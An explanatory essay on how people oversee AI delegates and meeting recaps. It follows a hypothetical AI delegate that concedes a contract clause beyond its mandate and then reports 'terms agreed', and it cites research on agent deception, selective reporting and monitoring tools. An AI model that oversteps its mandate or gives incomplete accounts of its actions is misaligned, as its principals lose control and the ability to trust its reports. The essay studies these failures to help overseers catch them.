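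A separate summarizer also can't explain why the delegate spoke as it did, so the manager could collect both accounts and have software compare them. If the summary lists clause 14 as open and the delegate reports resolving it, she knows to check that clause. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both could have made the same mistake.

Linking each statement to the record makes false claims easier to catch. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, so they don't have to rely on the agent's word. In the supplier call, "resolved" would have to link to a moment when someone settled the clause, and there isn't one. Xu and colleagues found that deception under inducement was least common in software engineering (37.2%, compared with 74.3% in medicine and life sciences), perhaps because tests can expose a false claim about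 code. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed in many other ways.

Links are a poor safeguard against selective reporting. The agent that updated the playlist could have linked every song it added without mentioning the ones it removed. To catch such omissions, the software has to go through the record and check whether each of the delegate's remarks appears in the report, as it would when checking a summary. It would still have to recognize "We can probably live with that" as a possible commitment, and the manager would have to spend part of the evening following the links.

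## What people learn from a recap instead of attending

If the manager is too tired to follow the links, she will know only what she takes in from the account itself. Tests of summaries don't measure how much a reader takes in, because they only compare one text with another. Some researchers have measured it by giving people a record of a meeting they missed and checking what they could say about it afterwards.

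She has four main ways to catch up on the supplier call. The AMI Consortium's *Meeting Browsing* (2007), a survey of software for searching recorded meetings, estimates that people listen at around 150 words per minute but can read at 600. With enough training, they can also follow speech at up to three times its normal speed. For a 45-minute call of about 6,500 words, this gives her the following choices:

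| What she uses | Rough time | How she could miss the concession |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | 45 minutes, or 15 at triple speed | Her attention wanders at minute 31 |
| The transcript | 11 minutes at 600 words per minute, 22 at half that speed | She skims past six harmless-looking words |
| A summary | A minute or two | The summary omits or softens it |
| A summary and a chatbot that answers questions about the call | A few minutes more | She doesn't think to ask about liability |

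### Half an hour saved, one detail lost

In 2023, Microsoft tested its AI assistant, Copilot, on 60 of its employees. The company scripted and recorded a 35-minute video meeting in which four colleagues discussed a team offsite, with realistic debate, crosstalk and digressions. Each participant had to write an email of 200 to 300 words summarizing the meeting. Both groups had the recording, but one used Copilot and the other had a transcript. Microsoft scored the emails for 15 relevant details.

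The Copilot group took 11 minutes and 13 seconds to catch up on the meeting and write an email about it, and included 11 of the 15 details. The group without Copilot took 42 minutes and 34 seconds and included 12. The Copilot group didn't have time to watch the whole meeting at normal speed. The other group did, but still left out three details.

The extra 31 minutes therefore yielded one more detail. Whether that justifies the time depends on the detail. One more detail from a weekly status meeting might be worth nothing. But suppose the liability concession were one of the 15 details and all of them were equally easy to miss. The manager would miss it 4 times in 15 with Copilot and 3 times in 15 without, a difference of about 7 percentage points. If missing it would cost her company $40,000, the extra half hour would be worth about $2,700.

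Some details were probably easier to miss than others, though. Summaries tend to lose hints of disagreement more readily than prices or dates, so the gap could be wider for the concession. Microsoft reported only the totals, so it's unclear whether people missed part of the debate or the location of the offsite.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Microsoft put people in the Copilot group if they already had access to Copilot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as enthusiasm for new software. Microsoft also sells Copilot. But the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, and a current assistant might well close the gap of one detail. In another Microsoft experiment from that year, 147 people did three tasks, including summarizing a recorded meeting. Across the three tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between people with Copilot and people without it.

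Participants liked the recap. Those with Copilot found the work 58% less draining and felt twice as productive. In a survey of early customers that autumn, 86% of the regular users of Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, said it made catching up easier. That doesn't show whether they learned everything important, because someone who missed a concession could also find catching up easy.

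### When a recap beats the recording

Copilot did better in an experiment by Edelman and Ngwe, in *The Effect of Microsoft Copilot in a Multi-lingual Context*. They asked 77 native Japanese speakers to review a meeting held in English. Half watched the video, and half could use Copilot's recap, which combined a summary with a chatbot that answered questions about the meeting. Another 83 Japanese speakers did the same with a meeting that followed the same script in Japanese. The table shows how many multiple-choice questions each group answered correctly. Two of the percentages are calculated from the paper's figures for how much Copilot closed the gap to a perfect score.

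| | Meeting in English | Meeting in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Video | About 84% | 94.8% |
| Recap and chatbot | 97.5% | About 97% |

For the English meeting, people with the recap got 16.4% more answers right and were more than twice as likely to get all of them right. They also did slightly better than people who watched the meeting in their own language. For the Japanese meeting, the recap's advantage was only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

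Edelman and Ngwe had both contributed to a 2023 Microsoft report on Copilot's effect on productivity, so this experiment isn't fully independent of Microsoft either. Its result is still compatible with the lost detail in the missed-meeting experiment, for three reasons.

A written summary adds more for people who struggle with the language of a video, because they learn less from watching it. If a manager's supplier negotiated in a language she reads well but finds hard to follow when it's spoken quickly, she might understand more from a recap than from the recording.

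The test also seems too easy to detect much of a loss. People who watched the Japanese video got nearly everything right, so the questions must have been fairly easy for anyone who understood the language.

The most important reason for the manager is that people answering a multiple-choice question know what to look for. If someone asked her "Who pays for losses from late deliveries?", she could ask a chatbot and get a useful answer in seconds. Someone writing an email about the meeting has to work out what mattered without that kind of prompt. Catching up on the supplier call is much more like writing the email, because nobody has told her that liability came up.

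A question-answering tool would therefore help the manager most if she asked it the same questions she requires her delegate to answer after every call. It might still miss an objection as indirect as Marta Lind's, but she would at least be looking for objections.

In both experiments, the people with Copilot had more than the summary. Microsoft's employees used Copilot with the recording, and the Japanese speakers had the chatbot. A manager who reads only "terms agreed" has less to work with than any of them, so she shouldn't expect to do as well.

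### Whether people attend fewer meetings

If a recap saves half an hour, people with access to one might start skipping meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in a field experiment that ran from September 2023 to October 2024. The experiment included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, and a randomly chosen half received Copilot. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research. The researchers could see how long people spent in meetings, email and documents, which Microsoft's software recorded, but not what anyone wrote or said.

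Getting Copilot didn't significantly change how long people spent in meetings. They averaged 5.2 hours a week in Teams meetings beforehand, and the estimated increase of five minutes could be chance. But people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. People were more likely to use Copilot in Teams than in their email or in Word, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the missing effect on meetings.

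There was one small sign that people relied on recaps. Before the experiment, workers joined more than five minutes late or left more than five minutes early in 31% of their meetings. Access to Copilot raised that share by half a percentage point, or one extra meeting in 200. The data don't show whether anyone used a recap to catch up on what they missed.

Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. A worker can change how they handle email without asking anyone, but shortening or dropping a meeting takes agreement from colleagues, few of whom had Copilot. The time saved elsewhere may even have gone into meetings. In Microsoft's survey, 16% of people who said they saved over half an hour a day were using that time for more meetings.

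This result is two years old and concerns software that could listen but not speak. A recap lets an absent person catch up but not answer a question or object to a plan, so colleagues still have a reason to want them there. A delegate partly removes that reason, so it might change attendance more than Copilot did.

The finding also affects how much the manager should trust other people's praise for recaps. If workers went to as many meetings as before, many of those who read a recap had probably been in the room. Someone who heard the exchange about clause 14 would see "terms agreed" and remember that it wasn't so simple. The manager wasn't on the call and can't correct the summary from memory.

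### Finding out how a decision came about

A score out of 15 details is a poor measure of whether someone understood why the meeting went as it did. If the manager learns that the supplier lowered its price, but not that the liability concession may have prompted the cut, she may think her delegate bargained well.

People want to know the reasons behind decisions, but perhaps not when they are catching up. *When Users Meet Technology* (Popescu-Belis, Lalanne and Bourlard, 2011) reviews studies of what people look for in meeting records. In one, eight people imagined software that wrote intelligent minutes, and the arguments for decisions were among the things they most wanted included. When they imagined catching up on a meeting they had missed, they emphasized the gist and a to-do list. Someone who read only those two after missing a meeting with a supplier would learn what the supplier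 expects next but not what it objected to.

In another study in the review, 28 people wrote roughly 300 questions they would ask of a meeting archive. Twelve of these people imagined they had missed a project meeting. One main kind of question was about how attendees had interacted, including their decisions and disagreements.

In *Extrinsic Summarization Evaluation* (2009), Murray, Kleinbauer and colleagues tested whether people could reconstruct a decision from the record. They gave 50 people recordings of four meetings in which a team designed a remote control, and 45 minutes to explain how the team had decided to separate the common functions from the rarely used ones. Participants had to describe the final decision, the alternatives and the arguments for and against them. The answer was spread over all four meetings. The team first considered making two remotes, then a sliding compartment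 for the complex functions, then an on-screen menu, and settled the details in the last meeting.

All participants could read the full transcripts and play the video, but each group of ten had a different aid for navigating them. Judges counted the relevant points in each answer. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they had completed the whole task.

| Aid | Relevant points found | Felt they had completed the task |
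|---|---|---|
| 20 keywords per meeting | 4.25 | 2.3 |
| Key remarks from an error-filled automatic transcript | 5.05 | 2.3 |
| Key remarks from an accurate transcript | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Partly automatic summary | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Summary written by a person | 9.45 | 3.2 |

People with the human summaries found more than twice as many points as people with keywords, although both groups had the same recordings. With so few people in each group, this was the only clear difference in the number of points.

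Those summaries were also short, with at most 200 words in each of four sections, while the lists of key remarks came to about 7,100 words for the four meetings. The summaries' advantage may have come partly from their layout, which included a section for decisions and let readers click on a sentence to see the remarks that supported it. People who used the summaries began writing after about 9 minutes, compared with 16 for the keyword group.

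The automatic transcript got about 39% of words wrong, far more than a good system would today. People who had it complained, but they adapted by using the list of key remarks to find a promising moment and then playing the recording to hear what someone had said. They clicked the audio and video controls about 40 times each, compared with averages of 14 to 21 in the other groups. The manager could also play the recording from minute 31, but only if her software kept the audio.

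The experiment fits what AMI Consortium researchers concluded from interviews and from fieldwork by Whittaker and colleagues in two firms. People rarely wanted to go through a whole meeting again. They wanted short, relevant parts, which they could reach through categories such as decisions and actions. Much of this work involved people who had attended, which made it easier for them to find those parts. For example, users of one early recording system typed "ha" whenever they heard something they would want to replay. The manager can't mark a call she didn't hear, but her delegate could mark every point at which it noticed it had gone beyond its mandate.

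### Feeling informed

The last column of the table suggests that people had some idea of how well they had done. But across all 50, the correlation between people's ratings and the number of points they found was only 0.39, so the ratings account for about 15% of the variation in scores. Quite a few people found little but felt they had finished, while relatively few found a lot but felt they had not.

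Murray and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know how much there was to find. Someone who has found four or five relevant points may reasonably think those are all of them, when the best answers had 16 or 17. They compare this with a 2008 experiment by Whittaker and colleagues, in which people used meeting software to answer one question about a meeting's gist and others about specific facts. Those participants also often overestimated how well they had done.

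The manager is in the same position when she reads a recap of price, delivery and next steps. It answers the questions she had before the call but doesn't show how much else the two sides discussed. A list of every topic raised, with one-line entries such as "Liability, minute 31", might give her a better sense of what the recap leaves out. Popescu-Belis and colleagues mention a collection of about 60 queries from professionals in which a list of topics was the most common request.

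Polished notes may make the problem worse. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of note-taking help in an experiment with 30 students. Each student tried all three, each with a different short lecture video. The software offered structured notes every minute or two, a brief summary about every 15 seconds, or only a transcript. Students could drag any of this into their own notes. They then took a test without their notes and revised their answers using them.

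| Help from the software | Score without notes | Score with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Structured notes | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Brief summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| Transcript only | 11.9 | 13.3 |

Students did worst with the structured notes, although they liked these most and rated them highest for improving their understanding. Even when they could look things up in the notes, they scored well below students who had used the brief summaries. One student expected the notes to help but "couldn't remember where it is".

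The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. Students' ratings of their own engagement didn't differ significantly across the three kinds of help. The evidence for lower engagement is the test scores and the fact that students changed 40% of the brief summaries they copied but only 8% of the structured notes. Less help wasn't always better, since the brief summaries also beat the transcript.

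The structured notes may have hurt these students by giving them an excuse to stop listening to the lecture. That can't happen to the manager, who wasn't on the call, but she can accept a finished recap without thinking about it, much as the students accepted the structured notes. If she instead received brief notes on each part of the call and wrote her own two-line account of what the sides had agreed, she might notice that she couldn't say what happened to clause 14. This would take longer than reading a recap, and the experiment didn't include anyone who had missed the lecture.

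### Watching from the delegate's seat

*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues, 2025) proposes "stand-in enhanced asynchronous meetings" (SEAM), in which the absent person experiences the meeting instead of reading about it. An avatar attends a virtual-reality meeting with the absent person's prepared answers to the agenda items. Later, that person puts on a headset and watches the recording from the spot where the avatar stood. They can pause it at any point to record a reply, which the others can then watch.

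The researchers tried this with 45 people. In the first study, 15 pairs spent about seven minutes planning a weekend with a stand-in for Lee, a fictional friend. A researcher controlled the stand-in, playing recorded answers about the place, the activity and the food. If anyone asked about something else, the stand-in offered to reply later. In the second study, 15 other people watched a recorded meeting as though they were the person who had missed it.

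The viewers felt included because the people in the recording had given the stand-in their attention and talked to it. The people in the meeting took the stand-in's answers as genuine input from the absent friend and used them to reach a decision. This is a mixed result for the manager, since it suggests that Lind would take "We can probably live with that" as the manager's own view.

Feeling included is also different from understanding what happened. Bai and colleagues deliberately ran the first study without a comparison group because they wanted to explore people's reactions to an unfamiliar idea. The studies don't show whether someone learns more from the stand-in's viewpoint than from an ordinary video or a recap. A friendly chat about a weekend also contains little that anyone would want to hide or soften.

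Even so, parts of the design would suit the supplier call. The stand-in's offer to reply later would have conceded nothing at minute 31, and the recording would keep Lind's tone and gestures. Bai and colleagues imagine software that shortens a recording to fit the time a viewer has, but leave this for later work. Without it, the manager would have to spend 45 minutes in a headset, and she sent a delegate to save that time.

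Recorded replies would work best among colleagues who expect to return to the same discussion. A coworker might well come back and hear the manager say that she never agreed to change clause 14. But Lind would probably have told her own company by then that the clause was gone, so the manager would do better to phone her.

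## The work of checking the record afterwards

The manager will think of phoning Marta Lind only if she finds out about minute 31. If her recap reads "terms agreed", she has to find the exchange in the record herself. Her chances of finding it depend on how much of the record she goes through and whether anything prompts her to look there.

### How long it takes to read everything

Suppose the people on a call speak 150 words a minute between them, and the manager reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for someone who wants to follow the text. A 45-minute call comes to 6,750 words, which take her 28 minutes to read. If she sends delegates to ten such calls a week, she avoids 7.5 hours of meetings but has 4.7 hours of transcripts to read. Writing mandates and answering the delegates' questions further reduce the 2.8 hours she saves.

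She could read only part of each transcript. If she picks nine of the 45 minutes at random and the concession takes up a single minute, her chance of reading it is 9/45, or 20%. For a 90% chance, she would have to read about 41 of the 45 minutes. The odds improve if the subject comes up more than once. If the two sides mention liability in three separate minutes, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is:

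1 − (36/45 × 35/44 × 34/43) = 50%

She would then have to recognize a passing remark about liability as a reason to read on.

| How she checks ten calls | Time per week | Chance of reading a one-minute concession in one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Every transcript | 4.7 hours | 100% |
| Two whole transcripts, chosen at random | 56 minutes | 20% |
| Nine random minutes of each call | 56 minutes | 20% |

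Reading whole transcripts is probably a better use of the same 56 minutes, because a line like "We can probably live with that" means little to someone who hasn't read what came before it.

Random checks are much better at revealing a habit than at catching one mistake. If the delegate exceeds its mandate in one call in ten and the principal reads two whole transcripts a week, she has an 88% chance of reading at least one such call within ten weeks (1 − 0.9²⁰). She could then tighten the mandate, but by then a supplier who had been given an unauthorized concession would have been relying on it for a while.

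### Why people check less than they intend

These odds apply only if the manager reads the record and pays attention throughout. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which software developers described spot-checking their agents' work and relying on rules of thumb instead of reviewing all of it. In another study it cites, four engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. Developers may also have an easier job than the manager. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents relatively small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards.

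Errors are hard to spot from a recap alone. A false sentence can be as fluent and confident as a true one, and an omission leaves no sentence to question. Serious errors may also be rare enough that people stop expecting them. If one recap in 20 has a serious error, someone who checks one every working day will typically find nothing for weeks.

Requiring a check doesn't guarantee that anyone checks properly. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with an AI assistant that finds research papers and drafts a review of them. The software paused at three points until the user approved its work, which took only a single confirmation. Afterwards, 22 of the 63 expressed high trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 22 were neutral, and 19 expressed low trust. People who expected to save more time tended to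 trust it more, though the correlation was only 0.30.

The question measured an attitude, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check. Some participants may also have thought "additional" meant checks beyond those the software required. Still, a manager could click "Reviewed" under a recap she has only glanced at. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where an unnoticed error would do the most harm. Her software could, for example, make her open the source passage for each commitment before she approves the recap. Islam and colleagues also cite research in which measures that forced people to think reduced overreliance on AI but got lower ratings from users, so she might resent the extra step.

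A warning at the bottom of the recap would be less annoying but probably wouldn't help much. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of how people deal with wrong answers from AI. They distinguish suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because someone can suspect an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured suspicion or checking, so it is often unclear at which step people went wrong.

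In one of those studies, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Links to sources seemed to help because they made checking easier, while explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. So "AI notes may contain errors" would probably help the manager less than "Recaps often leave out objections. The supplier discussed clause 14 at minute 31." But these studies mostly involved people using AI for answers or advice, and the manager may behave differently when reading about a meeting.

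### What doctors find in AI-written notes

Medicine has the best measurements of this kind of review. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

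The typical doctor changed 9% of the words, but individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no changes. Doctors may have read those notes carefully and found nothing wrong, since about two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no problems. The wide range could reflect different tastes in writing as well as different levels of care.

A more systematic search of other notes found errors in a similar share. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to look for errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Two models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled any disagreement. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked 33 of the surviving errors between them and upheld all but one. They also upheld 13 suspected errors that the models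 had rejected, so the true rate may be higher, unless clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker flags.

One scribe turned a choice between two antibiotics into prescriptions for both. Another recorded that the clinician had fitted a thumb splint, although the clinician had immediately withdrawn that suggestion and chosen a wrist brace. If the purchasing manager's delegate suggested two alternatives or withdrew an offer, similar mistakes would mislead her about what it had promised.

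A single fabrication seems to be more dangerous than a single omission, but omissions may do more harm overall. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026) cites research that found fabrications in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of these, 44% of the fabrications and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Serious fabrications therefore affected about 0.65% of note sentences, and serious omissions about 0.58% of transcript sentences. Since a transcript usually has many more sentences than a note, serious omissions were probably more numerous.

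Human review can remove many errors. In another study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may be too optimistic for AI summaries, because a misheard word often looks odd on the page. O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

Review also takes up some of the time a scribe saves. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. Doctors with one product spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those with no scribe, while the 1.7% drop with the other could be due to chance. The doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, so the saving per visit where one was used may have been larger. They reported "occasionally" noticing clinically significant inaccuracies.

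In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, doctors took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that speed, the manager could edit ten recaps in 45 minutes, but she couldn't check them against her own memory as the doctors could, because she was not on the call. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, half the assessments took place within about four hours of the visit. A doctor can remember ordering a blood test that is missing from the plan, while the manager can only notice that something looks odd or doesn't fit her mandate.

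Doctors seem to use this memory a lot. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined changes to AI drafts from 200 consultations. The most common changes concerned facts, especially orders such as lab tests and procedures (40.0%). Far fewer concerned terminology (11.6%) or style (7.2%). Even with this memory to draw on, some of the 279 doctors who gave feedback for *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found extensive editing a burden.

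### When the reviewer wasn't there

One medical experiment comes closer to the manager's position. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment plan. After the interview, it drafts a note and a message to the patient. A doctor who took no part in the conversation reviews both drafts next to the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

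In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The manager's ratio was similar, at 28 minutes of reading for a 45-minute call, although typed and spoken conversations move at very different speeds.

The doctors accepted g-AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Their edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios and better in at most 6.7%. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct 81.7% of the time, which left little to improve, so the experiment doesn't establish how well an absent reviewer would catch a serious mistake. But it suggests that someone who missed a conversation can make a good account of it worse. For example, if the manager's recap correctly lists liability as unresolved, she might wrongly mark it resolved because her delegate reported settling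 the point.

Review couldn't make up for questions that nobody had asked. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either group of human clinicians did, but the reviewing doctor couldn't find the rest in the transcript.

Because g-AMIE left the diagnosis and treatment plan to the doctors, they could correct a mistake before the patient acted on it. The manager lacked this advantage because the supplier had heard the delegate's concession hours before she opened her recap.

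### Reviewing what an agent did

The manager could also look through her delegate's action log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies, each with 12 people, on how well such records help users find mistakes. Their agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

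In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, ordering a pizza, one participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added all three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A log entry such as "message sent to manager" could be wrong in the same way, so her software should record whether the message arrived.

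Participants also found the records long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back if "I don't check it immediately". The manager won't see her delegate's log until the evening, when she may have several others to read.

The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display organized around what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The manager could make the same mistake if her log shows that the delegate checked the mandate, agreed a price and dealt with a query about clause 14. Each step sounds sensible, but the log doesn't show how the delegate dealt with the query.

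For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants. A similar display for the supplier call could include the line "Assumed that permission to close the deal covered liability", which would direct the manager to the problem. But if the software omitted that assumption, the display might make her more confident that nothing was wrong.

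### Pointing the manager to minute 31

A better recap would let her move from a short account to the words behind it. Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025), in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, built two versions of this idea:

- **Highlights** list key points and tasks. Clicking "show context" reveals up to three remarks before and after the one that the software picked out.
- **Chapters** divide the whole meeting by topic. Each has a title and a one-line summary, which opens into more detailed notes with links to the transcript.

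Highlights take the least time to read. If the software picked out "We can probably live with that", the three remarks before it would include Lind's objection to clause 14. But if the software didn't select that reply, there would be no highlight to click. Seven Microsoft employees tried both versions on their own recent meetings, and six found some of the highlights irrelevant to them. The highlights also didn't capture different viewpoints in any depth.

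Chapters cover the whole call, so the manager could at least see that it had a section on liability. Asthana and colleagues' software writes one note for every eight remarks, on the assumption that a remark averages about eight words, which would produce roughly 105 notes for her call. If each note were 20 words long, she could read them all in about nine minutes, instead of 28 for the transcript. A note could still soften the objection, and she might never open the chapter if its title were "Contract details". Everyone in the study had attended their meetings, so it can't show whether chapters would help someone who had not.

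Alerts could save her from opening every chapter. Software would search the transcript for commitments and objections, compare them with her mandate and send her the relevant passages. Alerts could be especially useful for serious failures, which experienced users in a survey by Mittal and colleagues expected to be harder to notice. If each call produced four alerts and each alert took a minute to check, she would spend 40 minutes a week checking alerts from ten calls. Reading transcripts at random for 40 minutes would give her a 14% chance of seeing the concession, so alerts would be a better use of her time even if they caught one concession in five.

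*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitoring software can do something similar for agents on long tasks. The monitor has to find important choices that the agent didn't tell the user about and point to the evidence. These include departures from the instructions, as well as assumptions the agent made because the instructions were incomplete. The delegate's concession is of the second kind. An alert that looked only for contradictions of the mandate would miss it, because the mandate doesn't mention liability.

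People may not mind dealing with alerts one at a time. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested software that highlights conflicts when someone adds new information to a list, such as an AI agent's record of a user's preferences. Half of the 12 participants first flagged the conflicts and then resolved them individually, although the software could revise the whole list at once. Participants did not report a significantly higher workload than with a more automated tool. Similarly, the manager's software could show her the conflict between the call and her mandate before suggesting what to do. Otherwise she might approve a polished email to the supplier without noticing that it accepts the concession.

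The principal can ask a chatbot about the record in seconds, but the experiments on catching up with missed meetings suggest that this works best when she already knows what to ask. A positive answer is easy to check if the chatbot quotes the transcript and gives the time of the passage. If she asks whether the delegate made any concessions and the answer is no, there is no passage to check. She could make a negative answer easier to check by asking for every sentence in which the delegate agreed to something and judging for herself which ones matter.

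### What a second model can add

The manager could also have another model compare the recap with the transcript. This works well for statements that are in the recap. In research that Fox and colleagues cite in *One note in three*, an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries.

A second model is much less helpful for omissions. The most sensitive method in the study of AI judges by Fox and colleagues caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. Suppose it performed equally well on 100 meeting recaps, and 18 of them omitted something important, the same proportion as in the doctors' pilot:

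| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recaps with an important omission | 7 | 11 |
| Complete recaps | 5 | 77 |

More than half of the flags would be correct, so the manager should follow them up. But 11 of the 88 unflagged recaps, or about 13%, would still omit something important, compared with 18% of all recaps before the check. The check may perform worse in practice, because the settings that worked on the test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

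A checker's instructions may matter more than the number of checkers. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same suspected errors with either a strict or a lenient instruction about what counted as an error. The model upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to the strict reviewer changed the result by only about one percentage point. A strict instruction would leave the manager with less to read, but the checker might dismiss Lind's objection because Lind never refused outright. The manager could use a lenient instruction for anything outside her mandate and a strict one for the rest.

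Two independently written recaps would probably differ in too many places to check. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison of medical scribes in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent across products for the same consultation. The manager could compare only the commitments in each recap, but both recaps might leave out the same commitment.

### Corrections from people who were there

If the manager misses an internal meeting, colleagues who attended can correct the recap from memory. This takes almost no effort from her, and they may notice omissions that she and the software can't. Participants in Asthana and colleagues' study wanted to use recaps as shared documents in which a group could agree on what had happened. They added or edited lines for fairly consistent reasons but deleted them for widely varying ones. A deleted line could be wrong or just irrelevant to the person who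 removed it, so the manager's software should let her see deletions.

On the supplier call, everyone except the delegate works for the supplier. The manager could send Lind the recap and ask for corrections. This would take a minute and might reveal what Lind thinks happened to clause 14, but Lind has no reason to correct "terms agreed" if she believes the agreement favors her. If the manager already knew about the exchange, she could ask whether Lind also considers liability still open. The manager could also ask a question after every call that doesn't require knowing what to look for, such as "What do you understand us to have accepted?"

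She should ask it before the recap goes any further. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, warn that once a doctor signs a note, other people and programs may copy, summarize or act on its errors. The manager's colleagues could likewise enter "terms agreed" in the purchasing system and use it to write the mandate for the next call. The next delegate would then treat clause 14 as settled.

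## What the principal is bound by and what can still be undone

Accurate information gives the manager control only over things she can still change. If she finds the exchange about clause 14 before "terms agreed" reaches the purchasing system, she may still be able to act on it. If she finds it only after Marta Lind has renewed the supplier's insurance without cover for late deliveries, she can use the record to understand the dispute but not to prevent it.

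How much she can undo depends on what the delegate did:

| What the delegate does | Example | What she can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an opinion | "Clause 14 does look strict" | Say that she disagrees | Lind knows where the buyer might give way |
| Discloses information | "We can wait two more weeks" | Ask Lind to keep it confidential | Lind can use it in every later negotiation |
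| Makes a provisional agreement | "Agreed, if she confirms by Thursday" | Refuse before the deadline | Lind may have turned away another buyer |
| Makes a contract | "We accept the contract without clause 14" | Renegotiate, or pay to get out of it | Her company has to perform until the supplier releases it |

A contract is the most formal of these acts, but a disclosure is harder to undo, because no payment will make Lind forget that the buyer has two weeks to spare. So the manager has to control disclosures before the call, through the mandate. That may not be enough, because the delegates Hu and colleagues tested often raised points from the mandate when the real person hadn't.

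"We can probably live with that" could be an opinion or an acceptance, depending partly on whether the delegate has the power to accept anything.

### If a colleague had gone to the call

Most of the law on representatives was written for people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules that US courts often follow, although it isn't law. A colleague's promise would bind the manager's company if the colleague had actual authority, meaning that they reasonably believed, from what the manager had told them, that she wanted them to make it. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* explains that this authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the job. A colleague sent to settle price and delivery could argue that giving up clause 14 was necessary to close the deal.

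A Nebraska case in the casebook suggests the limits of that argument. When Manda Baker entered a nursing home, her son, Frank Koricic, signed the admission papers for her, as he had signed her medical forms for years. One of the papers was an agreement to settle any dispute by arbitration instead of in court. The court held that he had authority to sign what the home required for her admission, but not the arbitration agreement, because it was optional. A court applying the same reasoning to the supplier call would ask whether the colleague could have settled price and delivery without touching clause 14.

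Even without actual authority, the colleague could bind the company through apparent authority. Lind would have to reasonably believe that the colleague could agree to the change, and her belief would have to come from something the manager had said or done. The colleague's own assurance wouldn't be enough, but an email from the manager saying "Sam will settle the contract with you" might be. If Lind had no reason to know that Sam couldn't discuss liability, a private instruction to Sam wouldn't help the manager.

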